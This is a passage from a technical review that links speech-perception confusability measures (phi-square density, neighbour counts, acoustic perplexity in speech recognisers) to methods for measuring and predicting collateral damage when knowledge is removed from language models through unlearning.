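Phi-square predicted accuracy best for both heard and lipread words. For heard words, it explained a further 7% of the variation in accuracy after word frequency and the neighbour count. When the count was added after phi-square instead, it explained only 1% more, which could easily be chance. For lipread words, phi-square added 16% and the count again added 1%.

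Raw confusion probabilities, however, did no better than the count, so the improvement depended on how the researchers turned the errors into a similarity score. The raw measure left out the intelligibility of the spoken word and the frequencies of its competitors, so this wasn't a test of the full neighborhood activation model.

The comparison also leaves open how much a better description of the sounds could achieve. Phi-square uses measured errors, but it also differs from the count by using graded similarities and including every word in the dictionary. Strand and Sommers did not try a graded measure that needs no listeners, such as one based on how many features two consonants share. For lipreading, even the "number of neighbours" relied on measurements. It counted words that look alike, such as "bat", "mat" and "pat", and the researchers had used the students' own errors to work out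 which sounds look alike.

Using the same students and speakers for both tasks may have favoured phi-square. Strand's later test avoided this problem by taking the confusions from an older experiment with 122 other listeners. Fifty new listeners identified 388 words in noise. Word frequency, word length and sound-sequence frequency explained 4% of the variation in accuracy. The neighbour count added 3%, and phi-square density added a further 9%. Together, these measures explained only 16%, leaving most of the variation between words unexplained.

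Neighbour count and phi-square density often differ on which words face the most competition. For consonant-vowel-consonant words, the two measures correlate at only 0.34 in the database. "Both" has 15 neighbours, far below the average of 27, but its phi-square density is 65.8, well above the average of 42.4. "Nail" has 47 neighbours but a density of only 26.1.

Words with the same total competition can also differ in how that competition is spread. "Seat" and "dose" have the same density, but much of the competition for "seat" comes from a few very similar words, including "feet" and "seep", while more of the competition for "dose" comes from less similar words. Strand found that listeners did worse on words like "seat", and that taking the spread into account explained another 2% of the variation.

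### Using confusions from another setting

The last section showed that the similarity of two consonants can change greatly with the noise level, but the overall pattern of confusions is more stable. Strand's database combines answers from three noise levels because the confusions at different levels correlated at 0.62 to 0.99. The vowel confusions that Strand and Sommers measured in heavy noise also correlated at 0.68 to 0.89 with those that other researchers had measured in milder noise.

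Confusions measured with one set of speakers also seem usable for predicting how well people lipread words spoken by others. Feld and Sommers (2011), in *There Goes the Neighborhood*, took their confusions and their words from different speakers, and phi-square still explained differences in lipreading accuracy that the traditional measures missed.

"Cat" and "pat" sound alike in noise but look different on the lips, so confusions in hearing may not predict confusions in lipreading. In Strand and Sommers's experiment, competition between heard words did not predict lipreading accuracy (a correlation of −0.08), and competition between lipread words did not predict hearing accuracy (0.11). *Neural pathways for visual speech perception* describes an earlier study by Edward Auer, which likewise found that visual confusions predicted lipreading better than auditory ones did. Measured confusions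 can therefore be a poor guide to errors that arise in a different way from those measured.

### Calculating confusability for a speech recogniser

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Engineers can predict a recogniser's mistakes in much the same way as a listener's. They run the recogniser on speech with a known pronunciation and count how often it reports each *phone*, or speech sound, as another. The resulting table also records phones that the recogniser missed or added.

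To compare two words, a program lines up their pronunciations. For "cat" and "cast", the natural alignment matches *k* with *k*, the vowel with the vowel and *t* with *t*, and treats the *s* as an addition. With the probabilities from the earlier example and a 2% chance of adding an *s*, the score is $0.8\times0.9\times0.02\times0.85\approx0.012$. The program could instead match *t* with *s* and treat the final *t* as the addition. It keeps the most probable alignment. This is a weighted edit distance, in which the more common a confusion is, the smaller the difference it counts as.

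Traditional recognisers also contain an *acoustic model*, which gives the probability of a stretch of sound for each possible word. Engineers can use it to calculate confusability directly, for example by finding how probable the sound of "cat" would be if the speaker had said "cap". Doing this from recordings would require many examples of every word. The IBM patent *Determining and using acoustic confusability, acoustic perplexity and synthetic acoustic word error* (Axelrod, de Souza and colleagues, 2007) replaces the recordings with a second model that represents the sounds of the word being spoken.

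A recogniser must also consider which word is likely in context, which is the job of its *language model*. If $a$ is the sound and $h$ is the preceding text, the probability of word $w$ is

$$P(w\mid a,h)=\frac{P(a\mid w)\,P(w\mid h)}{\sum_x P(a\mid x)\,P(x\mid h)}$$

The sum covers every word in the recogniser's vocabulary. The structure is the same as in the neighborhood activation model, but each word's probability in context replaces its general frequency.

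### Perplexity and acoustic perplexity

Engineers often judge a language model by its perplexity, which ignores how the words sound. If a model gives "fifteen" and "fifty" a probability of one half each, its perplexity is 2, the same as if the two words were "fifteen" and "two".

*Acoustic perplexity* uses the probability of the correct word given both the sound and the context. If the recogniser assigns a probability of 60% to the correct word when given the sound of "fifteen", the acoustic perplexity for that word is $1/0.6\approx1.67$. If the alternative is "two" and the probability of the correct word is 99%, it is 1.01. The patent also describes a *synthetic acoustic word error rate*, which estimates the recogniser's error rate from calculated confusability.

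The results in the table, taken from ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, date from around 2000 and show why engineers wanted such measures. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 11 | about 0 |
| Letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4 |
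| Air travel information | 1,800 | 12 | 4 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15 |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20 |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30 |

Recognisers made twice as many errors on letters and digits as on Resource Management, a task with a far larger vocabulary and a higher perplexity. Many letter names, such as B, D and P, differ by only one consonant, and the preceding letters do little to distinguish them. ISIP concludes that performance depends most often on whether words that are likely in the same context sound alike. The tasks also differ in speaking style and recording quality, which probably explains part of the high error rate for conversation.

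Perplexity predicts recognition errors better when the sounds and the acoustic model stay the same. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen that changed only the language model. With a model that used one preceding word, the perplexity was 110 and the recogniser's error rate was 7.4%. With two preceding words, the perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%. Perplexity can therefore rank language models correctly for one task, but it can mislead an engineer who compares different tasks, because it ignores acoustic similarity.

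In *Predicting word correct rate from acoustic and linguistic confusability*, Bouwman, Cranen and Boves (2004) tried to predict a recogniser's accuracy from a transcript alone, assuming that recording conditions matched those in training. They hoped to estimate how much engineers could reduce errors by cleaning up the sound.

### Words that sound alike and fit the same sentence

A recogniser is likely to confuse similar-sounding words only when both are plausible in the sentence. It is unlikely to mistake "tea" for "key" after "I poured the", but it may confuse "him" with "them" after "I saw", because both are plausible there and can sound almost the same in rapid speech.

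*Which words are hard to recognize?* (Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning, 2010) analysed the errors of two recognisers on conversational speech. Earlier work had shown more errors on rare words, short words and very loud or fast speech, but nobody had carefully tested the effect of similar-sounding words. The paper's statistical analysis considered many possible causes together, so that an effect of word length, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of similarity.

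Goldwater and colleagues drew attention to *doubly confusable pairs*, which are words that sound alike and have similar probabilities in the language model. They propose that such pairs may also explain human errors better than a large number of neighbours does. Their proposal is based on machine errors, and it doesn't conflict with the listening tests above, because Strand's listeners heard every word after the same phrase, "Say the word", which didn't help them rule out competitors.

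### Choosing difficult examples for training

Engineers also use confusability to choose training data. Some recognisers accept a list of phrases that a user is likely to say, such as the names in a phone's address book. During training, the list contains the correct phrase and several wrong ones, called *negatives*. Random negatives are usually easy to reject. If the speaker says "Joan", a recogniser can rule out "Frederick" without learning much about either name, but it must distinguish similar sounds to rule out "John". The wrong phrases that a recogniser is most likely to confuse with the correct one are called *hard negatives*.

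Alon, Pundak and Sainath (2018), in *Contextual Speech Recognition with Difficult Negative Training Examples*, picked out names of people and places in the training transcripts and added similar-sounding phrases as negatives. This lowered the word error rate on several benchmarks. The largest reduction was 53.1%, which would bring an error rate of 10% down to 4.7%.

A phrase that confuses one recogniser may be easy for another. *Approximate Nearest Neighbour Phrase Mining for Contextual Speech Recognition* (2023) therefore argues that hard negatives should reflect the mistakes of the recogniser being trained, and that errors from a separate recogniser may be a poor substitute. Its method selects new negatives during training, so they can change as the recogniser improves.

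But the method looks for phrases with similar representations in the part of the network that processes the list, instead of counting those mistakes. This takes much less computation than running the recogniser on every possible phrase, and it suits *end-to-end* recognisers, which learn to turn sound into text without a separate pronunciation dictionary. However, similarity is again a proxy for confusion, because two phrases may be close inside the model without the recogniser confusing them.

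Hard negatives resemble the paired questions that Peleg and colleagues used in unlearning, because in both cases a close example shows the model where the boundary is.

### Where the simple count did as well

The neighbour count still improves predictions when measured similarity is also used. Gahl and Strand analysed 19,860 answers from 53 listeners who identified 394 words in noise. Words with more neighbours and words with a higher phi-square density were both harder to recognise, and each measure helped predict recognition after the researchers accounted for the other. The two measures were only weakly correlated, at 0.25.

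This differs from the 2011 finding that the neighbour count added nothing once phi-square was in the model. Gahl and Strand suggest that the extra effect of neighbours is small and needs many words to detect. They had also found no separate effect in an earlier analysis of only 118 words. The larger experiment suggests that a measure based on sound confusions misses something about how people recognise words, even though it is meant to predict recognition.

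The neighbour count also predicted how long speakers take to say a word better than phi-square density did. Gahl and Strand used recordings of conversations with 40 people in Columbus, Ohio, and controlled for the usual length of each sound, speaking rate, word frequency and how predictable the word was in context. Across the full set of more than 400 words, speakers pronounced words with many neighbours faster, but the effect was weak, and it was not statistically significant in a subset of 201 words. Phi-square density had no detectable effect.

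Gahl and Strand's explanation is that neighbours help speakers find a word in memory because they share some of its sounds, whether or not a listener would confuse the words. The measure that is easier to compute reflects those shared sounds, while phi-square was designed to predict mistakes in hearing.

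## Measuring removal damage the way confusion is measured

A developer who removes one capability and then tests the model on a hundred subjects gets one row of results. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports one for an image generator. After ESD erased "cat", a classifier's accuracy on generated pictures fell from 0.94 to 0.75 for lynxes, from 1.0 to 0.94 for tigers and from 0.84 to 0.42 for panthers. It stayed at 1.0 for houses and hot-air balloons. Panthers lost the most, but they also started with the lowest score. One row can't show whether the model associates panthers closely with cats or whether its panther pictures would have got worse after any erasure.

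Perception researchers measure confusion by presenting many items in turn and recording every answer. Unlearning researchers can similarly remove each of many targets separately from the same original model, then test every altered model on the same items. The results form a *damage matrix*, with a row for each target removed and a column for each item tested.

No published study appears to choose or score retained items using the confusions that listeners or speech recognisers make, so the procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts, but not together.

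Unlearning research on speech uses coarser measures. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) removes the influence of individual speakers and checks the word error rate on new recordings of the speakers it retains. A word error rate can show that a recogniser got worse, but not which words it now confuses. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) calls the field "nascent" and describes earlier work that erased particular phrases from a recogniser.

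Research on image classifiers comes closer to measuring removal damage the way confusion is measured. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) deliberately confused two classes in the training data and found the mix-up harder to undo for cats and dogs than for frogs and horses. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses counts from the confusion matrix to check whether a removal has cleared up such a mix-up. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) looked for side effects and found that accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47% after it removed the class "willow tree" from a classifier. It did not use such results to choose a retain set.

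### Filling the matrix

1. Choose many small targets of similar size. Su and colleagues used 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten from each of ten subject clusters.
2. Build one pool of evaluated items and keep all of it out of training. Include held-out text on every target, so that the matrix covers both directions of each pair, and some material far from all the targets.
3. Remove each target separately, with the same method and settings. Use no retain data, or the same general text every time.
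4. Bring every altered model to the same degree of forgetting.
5. Measure the perplexity of every item before and after, and enter the damage in the matrix.
6. Repeat the removals with new random seeds.

The third step uses the same retain data for every target. Otherwise, removing a target could look harmless only because its retain set happened to cover more of the pool.

There are two practical ways to match forgetting. The first is to save the model at intervals during removal and keep the version closest to a preset level. The second adapts a technique from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, which averages the weights from before and after removal:

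$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta$$

With $\lambda=0$ the mixture is the original model $\theta_0$, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the fully altered model $\theta$. Changing $\lambda$ needs no further training. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ until different methods retained equally well, then compared how much each had removed. Before matching, gradient ascent removed more and NPO retained more, so neither was clearly better. After matching, NPO removed more. To fill a damage matrix, a researcher would instead adjust $\lambda$ until forgetting was equal. A mixed model may have a different pattern of damage from one whose training stopped early, so every row should use the same approach.

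Damage has to be compared at equal levels of forgetting because the two don't grow in proportion. In Ko and colleagues' LLMU run, almost all the measured damage near the target came at the very end.

### The leakage ratio

Matching is never exact, so each cell should also take account of how much the model forgot. For target $i$ with forget set $F_i$ and evaluated item $j$, Su and colleagues' leakage ratio is

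$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_j^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_j^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_{F_i}^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_{F_i}^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

The ratio works as an exponent. If removal multiplies the forget set's perplexity by 5, it multiplies the item's perplexity by $5^{\rho}$:

| Leakage ratio | Item's perplexity multiplied by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | The item is unharmed |
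| 0.5 | 2.2 | Half the forget set's damage, on a log scale |
| 1 | 5.0 | The item suffers as much as the target |
| 1.2 | 6.9 | The item suffers more than the target |

A negative ratio means the item became easier for the model to predict. A ratio near 1 across a whole row means the removal wasn't selective at all.

The ratio becomes unstable when the model has forgotten little, because the denominator is close to zero. In Su and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent multiplied the forget set's perplexity by 5.20 on Llama-3.1-8B. NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65. A 2% error in measuring an item's perplexity changes the leakage ratio by 0.01 at a forgetting factor of 5.20, by 0.04 at 1.65, and by 0.41 at 1.05.

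Errors in the denominator are worse because they affect a whole row. If the true forgetting factor is 1.05 and the measured one is 1.03, every ratio in the row comes out about 65% too large. A small error on the forget set would then make removing the target look destructive everywhere. A researcher should therefore set a minimum level of forgetting, such as a doubling of perplexity, and leave out runs that don't reach it. Publishing the numerator and denominator separately would let others check the ratios.

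The result also depends on how the researcher averages over passages. If one passage's perplexity is unchanged and another's rises ninefold, the average factor is 5, but averaging the logarithms first gives a factor of 3. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of all the answer tokens, then converts the average to perplexity. This keeps one badly damaged passage from dominating a cell.

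### Targets, items and pairs

An item can have a high leakage ratio for three reasons. The target may be destructive everywhere, the item may be fragile under any removal, or there may be a specific link between the two. A simple model adds these together:

$$\rho_{ij}=\mu+t_i+v_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole matrix, $t_i$ is how far the average for target $i$ lies above or below it, and $v_j$ is the same for item $j$. The residual $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left, which includes both the specific link and measurement noise.

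The following numbers are invented:

| Target removed | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Column average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Target A is 0.10 above the overall average, and item 1 is also 0.10 above it. Without any specific link, removing A should therefore give item 1 a ratio of $0.30+0.10+0.10=0.50$. The actual ratio is 0.60, so the residual is +0.10. The same calculation for every cell gives:

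| Target removed | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

Removing A harms items 2 and 3 equally, with a ratio of 0.30 for both. The averages predict exactly this much harm for item 3, but more for item 2. Item 2 has the same ratio when B is removed, yet its residual suggests a link with B because removing B does little harm to anything else. With only two targets, the two residuals in each column are always equal and opposite, so this table can't distinguish a link between A and item 1 from an unusually weak link between B and item 1. Adding rows for other targets would distinguish them.

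The three causes call for different responses. Fragile items belong in the retain set for every removal, and the developer can list them once. When a target is destructive, the developer can narrow the forget set or try a gentler method, since no particular item explains the harm. Only specific links between a target and an item require a retain set chosen for that target.

Real matrices contain all three patterns. Su and colleagues found that some forget domains did broader damage than others and that some evaluated domains were more vulnerable. Bui and colleagues built a matrix for image concepts by generating 500 pictures of each concept after each erasure. "Bell cote" and "oboe" are fragile items, because they got worse whichever concept was erased. Fragility depends on the model, though, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 the fragile pair was "bell cote" and "projector". Bui and colleagues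 also found that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" cut accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% with every method. This is likely a specific link, although the result is again only one row.

A researcher should leave out the cells where an item shares its target's subject and fit the model to the remaining cells by least squares. The omitted cells will usually be the highest in the row, and some of the loss there may be intended, so including them would distort the averages.

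An additive model may also be wrong for these effects. Suppose target A does exactly twice as much damage as target B to every item, with invented ratios of 0.20 and 0.40 for A and 0.10 and 0.20 for B. No target is specifically linked to any item, but the additive model leaves a residual of 0.025 or -0.025 in every cell. Taking logarithms of the ratios would remove these false links, but ratios at or below zero have no logarithm. The alternative is to fit each ratio directly as the product of one number for the target and one for the item.

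Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested both kinds of model on what language models forget during ordinary fine-tuning, when nobody is trying to remove anything. One of their matrices has 85 newly learned tasks as rows and 141,876 documents as columns. For their OLMo models, multiplying one number per task by one number per document explained over half the variation in forgetting, and a sum of three such products explained about 69% or more. Products usually predicted the forgetting caused by new tasks better than the additive model did, though often only slightly. On OLMo-7B, the error was 7.14 with products and 7.40 with addition for tasks similar to those already measured.

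Newer and more capable models had more complicated patterns. Three products explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models but about 65% for OLMo2. If removal damage follows the same trend, specific links may account for more of it in current models than tests on a small, older model would suggest.

### The parallel with response bias

A fragile item in a damage matrix is like a popular answer in a confusion matrix, since both have high values in every row of their column. Subtracting each column's average from the damage matrix does roughly what the similarity choice model does when it separates response bias from similarity.

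The other two effects also have counterparts. In *Alphabetic letter identification*, Mueller and Weidemann (2012) estimated three influences on which letters people misread: how easy the displayed letter was to perceive (the target), how readily people gave each answer (the item), and how similar the two letters were (the pair). They also varied the *mask*, a pattern that makes the letter harder to see, and found that it affected all three estimates, although parts of the similarity pattern stayed the same across masks. The removal method may affect a damage matrix in a similar way, so a link that appears with NPO should count as a property of NPO until another method confirms it.

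Unlike confusion, damage has no fixed total. Every presentation in a confusion experiment gets exactly one answer, so each row of shares adds up to 1. If listeners answer *d* more often, they must answer something else less often. A removal, however, can harm every item or none. The choice model's formula divides by the row total, so its results always add up to 1, and researchers can't simply apply it to damage.

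Removal can also damage an item that the model doesn't confuse with the target. When Ko and colleagues' model answered the mushroom question with gibberish, it wasn't confusing mushrooms with drugs or weapons. Confusion can likewise occur with little damage. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) removed "dog" from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP then labeled most of the dog pictures it got wrong as "cat", but the classes it was meant to keep, including cats, were barely affected. A damage matrix would have shown almost no damage, even though the confusion matrix shows where the forgotten pictures went.

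### How much of the matrix repeats

Two removals of the same target can give different results if the training examples are in a different order or, in RMU, if the random vector is different. Some residuals will therefore be noise, and repeating the removals with new seeds shows how many.

Evidence on the size of this noise is mixed. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) ran its method three times on TOFU with each of two language models. The retention scores averaged 0.794 and 0.857, with standard deviations of only 0.008 and 0.018. Ko and colleagues' three LLMU runs varied far more. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* found that four seeds gave similar results for the first few removal steps and then drifted apart, so a matrix may be less repeatable after heavier forgetting. Scores averaged over many questions also vary less than single cells, because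 errors in different directions cancel.

Resampling the test questions shows how much a score depends on which questions the researcher asked, but it can't replace repeated runs because every resample comes from the same altered model. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning*, which used one training seed, makes this distinction explicitly. Repeated runs that reuse the same questions, in turn, can't show how much the score depends on those questions. Rinberg and colleagues saw small bumps at the same places in the curves of all their removal methods and traced them to the evaluation questions. Such bumps would recur with every seed and be mistaken for real item effects. Testing some of the items with a second set of questions would reveal them.

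There is also the question of which seed to change. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated variation between original models trained with different seeds from variation between removals applied to the same model. With $I$ original models and $J$ removals from each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

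For UNSIR, a method for image classifiers, the variance in accuracy on the forget set averaged 38.6 between starting models and 22.9 between removals from the same model. Ten removals from one model give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one removal from each of ten models. More removals from the one model cannot bring its standard error below 6.2, because they all start from the same place.

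A developer protecting one particular model only needs to repeat the removal with new random seeds, but showing that two subjects are linked in language models in general usually requires several original models. Training these is practical on a small benchmark, since Lanyon and colleagues could fine-tune a new one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes. Some removal methods involve no randomness, so new seeds would give identical results and make the matrix look perfectly reliable. For those methods, the researcher can draw a different sample of forget text for each target.

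Reliability limits how well any proxy can seem to work. If two runs of the matrix correlate at $r$, even a perfect predictor of the true damage can be expected to correlate with a single run at only $\sqrt{r}$. Neuroscientists call this limit a *noise ceiling*. Averaging $k$ runs raises the reliability to

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If $r=0.60$, the ceiling is 0.77 for one run, 0.90 for the average of three runs and 0.93 for the average of four. *From sound to source*, a study of how people and models recognise everyday sounds, applied this correction to three brain scans of each listener.

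When a proxy is meant to predict specific links, its ceiling should come from the residuals. Suppose the target and item effects in a matrix have a combined variance of 8, and specific links and noise each have a variance of 1. Two runs of the full matrix would correlate at 0.90, which gives a ceiling of 0.95. The residuals left after subtracting the averages would correlate at only 0.50, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. A proxy that correlates at 0.60 with the residuals would then be doing well, because it would reach about 85% of the ceiling ($0.60/0.71\approx0.85$).

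These formulas are for ordinary correlations and hold only approximately for rank correlations. The ceiling is also an estimate, so predictions can exceed it. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, the average correlation was 0.71 against a ceiling of 0.80, but predictions exceeded the ceiling in 17% of individual cases, partly because some reliability estimates were probably too low.

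### Probing the intact model

A damage matrix is measured after removal, which is too late for a developer who has to choose a retain set beforehand. It might help to test the original model by asking questions about one item and counting how often the model gives the answer for another. If the model says that one chemist was born in another's birthplace, it may not separate the two well.

*Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* provides a precedent with a simpler neural network. Researchers distorted images of letters, tested the network 150 times on each letter and correlated its confusion matrix with matrices from people. The distortion served the same purpose as Miller and Nicely's noise.

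Tests of language models also need questions hard enough to reveal confusion. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of leading models, the models named the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. They often did so even when they could answer separate questions about the deciding facts, so the errors came partly from mixing up the two people, not only from missing knowledge.

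Another option is to alter a name slightly. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave models altered versions of public figures' names, and the models treated them as the real person between 66% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 95% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time. This test measures how loosely a model matches names, so it would find neighbours with similar names but not people linked in other ways.

Probabilities are more sensitive than counts because they register a near-confusion even when the model answers correctly. For a question $x_j$ about item $j$, with correct answer $a_j$ and the target's corresponding answer $a_i$, one possible score is

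$$q_{ij}=\frac{p(a_i\mid x_j)}{p(a_i\mid x_j)+p(a_j\mid x_j)}$$

In an invented example, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and the target's answer 0.15, so the score is 0.20. If the model also gives the target's answer a probability of 0.12 on similar questions about unrelated people, most of the 0.15 reflects how common the answer is rather than a link to the target. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the errors they found to associations that were more frequent in pretraining. To correct for this response bias, the researcher should remove row and column averages here too. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the two answers should be similar in length or scored per token.

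The probe works for items that share a type of fact, such as people and their birthplaces. It is harder to apply to whole fields, because a question about vaccines has no obvious corresponding answer in virology. It also misses other kinds of error. *FactNet* (2026) classified wrong answers to factual questions and found that 34% confused related entities with similar names, while most of the others gave a wrong date or a distorted value.

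Even a good probe is only a candidate proxy for removal damage, because it measures which items the model mixes up before removal. Removal may disturb weights that two subjects share even if the model never confuses them, and the CLIP result shows that confusion can occur without harm to the neighbour. The test is whether probe scores recorded before removal predict the residuals of the damage matrix, and how close they come to the ceiling.

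### The cost in removal runs

Each combination of model and method requires one removal per target per seed. Su and colleagues ran 100 removals for each combination on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Using three seeds would make 300 runs, and checking a second method would make 600.

Each removal takes only about 65 updates, with 50 passages, five passes through them and four passages per update. Storage is a larger burden if the researcher keeps every altered model, because each takes up about 15 gigabytes and 100 of them fill 1.5 terabytes. The researcher can avoid this by scoring each model on the pool and then deleting it, but can't add new items later without repeating the removals. Matching by mixing weights requires extra evaluations but no extra training.

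Running all 100 targets once and repeating 20 of them twice more takes 140 runs and still gives an estimate of reliability. A pilot with 20 targets and three seeds takes 60 runs and covers 380 ordered pairs of different subjects, which is enough to find out whether the residuals repeat before doing more runs.

Jin and Ren's approach could reduce scoring time, though not the number of removals. For each new task, they measured forgetting on only 30 documents and estimated the rest from patterns in earlier rows. The drawback for choosing retain sets is that these estimates rely on patterns many rows share, so they are likely to miss an unusual link between one target and one item unless that item is among the 30.

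The probe requires no removals. With 100 items, 20 questions about each and 100 candidate answers per question, the original model scores short answers 200,000 times.

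## How well similarity predicts damage

Researchers can also use a damage matrix to test the proxies that are easier to compute. They score how similar each item is to each target before any removal, then compare those scores with the damage that follows. The few who have done this report anything from almost no relationship to a very close one. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they scored single items or averages over whole sets, and whether they looked at one removal at a time or many together.

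### Scoring a proxy

A developer choosing a retain set has one target and many candidate items, so a proxy has to put those items in the right order of risk. If no items tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_j$ is the difference between item $j$'s rank by similarity and its rank by damage.

A researcher should calculate the rank correlation between the proxy and the damage separately for each target and then average, because pooling the targets can hide a complete failure to rank items within each target. Suppose there are three targets, each with three evaluated items, and removing some targets causes far more damage than removing others. A proxy ranks the targets correctly but ranks the items within each target in reverse order. Its rank correlation is −1 for every target but 0.80 across all nine target-item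 pairs.

Rank correlation also gives every position equal importance, while a retain set has room for only some of the items. A second score therefore measures the share of the $k$ most damaged items that appear in the proxy's top $k$. For example, a proxy could order 950 of 1,000 items perfectly but put the 50 most damaged ones last. Its rank correlation would still be about 0.71, but a retain set of its top 50 would contain none of the 50 most damaged items, while a random set of 50 would contain 5% of them on average.

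The proxy should also work for targets and evaluated items that were not used to fit it. A prediction rule fitted to the damage other removals did to the same items can do well just by identifying which items are fragile. A similarity score provides information about the link between a target and an item only if it predicts the damage better than the item's average damage from other removals does.

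### One hundred removals from Wikipedia

Su and colleagues tested on a large scale whether damage is predictable. They cut a Wikipedia collection into passages, computed an embedding for each, and used a clustering algorithm to group them by subject into ten clusters of 202 to 3,276 passages. They discarded passages that fitted no cluster, which probably made the task easier than a real one, since every remaining passage had a clear subject.

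They used these clusters to draw the 100 forget sets described in the last section. They removed each set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They then tested every altered model on text from all ten clusters, which gave a 100-by-100 matrix for each of the six combinations of model and method.

The table shows the average results for Llama after gradient ascent. The leakage ratios come from the average perplexities, so they are approximate.

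| Evaluated text | Perplexity multiplied by | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1 |
| Same cluster | 3.80 | 0.81 |
| Other clusters | 2.42 | 0.54 |

Text closer in subject to the target was damaged more in all six combinations. But text on other subjects already had a leakage ratio of 0.54, and sharing the target's subject added only 0.27. About two-thirds of the damage to same-cluster text would therefore probably have happened to any text, and similarity can help predict only the remaining third. Gradient ascent used no retain data here, and adding a retain loss would probably have reduced the damage common to all text.

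It is less clear how much the forget sets differed from one another. Su and colleagues report that the largest effect among the 100 sets was 2.15 times the smallest. They give the same figure for the gap between the forget set and other clusters, where it is correct (5.20/2.42), so the figure for the 100 sets may be a copying error. The differences between sets matter because predicting damage is more useful when some forget sets cause much more damage than others.

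### Eighty features and three regressors

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the leakage ratio for each pairing of a forget set with an evaluated set. They used 80 features that can be calculated without running a removal or computing gradients. Some features describe a single set, including the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and how similar its passages are to one another. Others compare the two sets, including the cosine similarity and straight-line distance between their average embeddings (*centroids*), and ratios such as the average passage length in one set divided by that in the other.

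They fitted three kinds of regressor, which are programs that learn to predict a number from features. *Ridge regression* predicts with a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. A *random forest* averages many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data. *Gradient-boosted trees* are decision trees fitted one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it.

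They cross-validated on the 90 forget sets from nine clusters, holding out each cluster in turn and fitting the regressors on the other eight. They kept the tenth cluster for a final test. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in leakage that the predictions explain. The last column shows the final-test result for whichever regressor did best in cross-validation.

| Model and method | Cross-validation, best regressor | Final test, best regressor | Final test, regressor chosen by cross-validation |
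|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The third column overstates what a developer could achieve because it reports whichever regressor scored best on the test. Choosing the regressor by cross-validation instead lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.64. This is still far better than guessing, but the final test covers only one subject.

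Some of this success may come from the regressors recognising passages that are easily damaged whichever set is removed. Su and colleagues describe only how they split the removed sets between training and testing. If the same evaluated passages appeared in both, the regressors could have learned from other removals which passages suffer most. The study doesn't compare the regressors with a rule that predicts the damage to each passage only from its average damage in other removals.

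In the ridge regression, the distance between the centroids of the forget set and the evaluated set had the strongest effect, with less damage at greater distances. Forget sets whose passages closely resembled one another did more damage. The weights on other features are harder to interpret. For example, variation in passage length within the forget set has a weight of +0.044 when measured in characters and −0.050 when measured in words, although the two measure nearly the same thing. The very small p-values are misleading if their calculation assumes that all pairs are independent, since the pairs come from only 100 removals on ten subjects.

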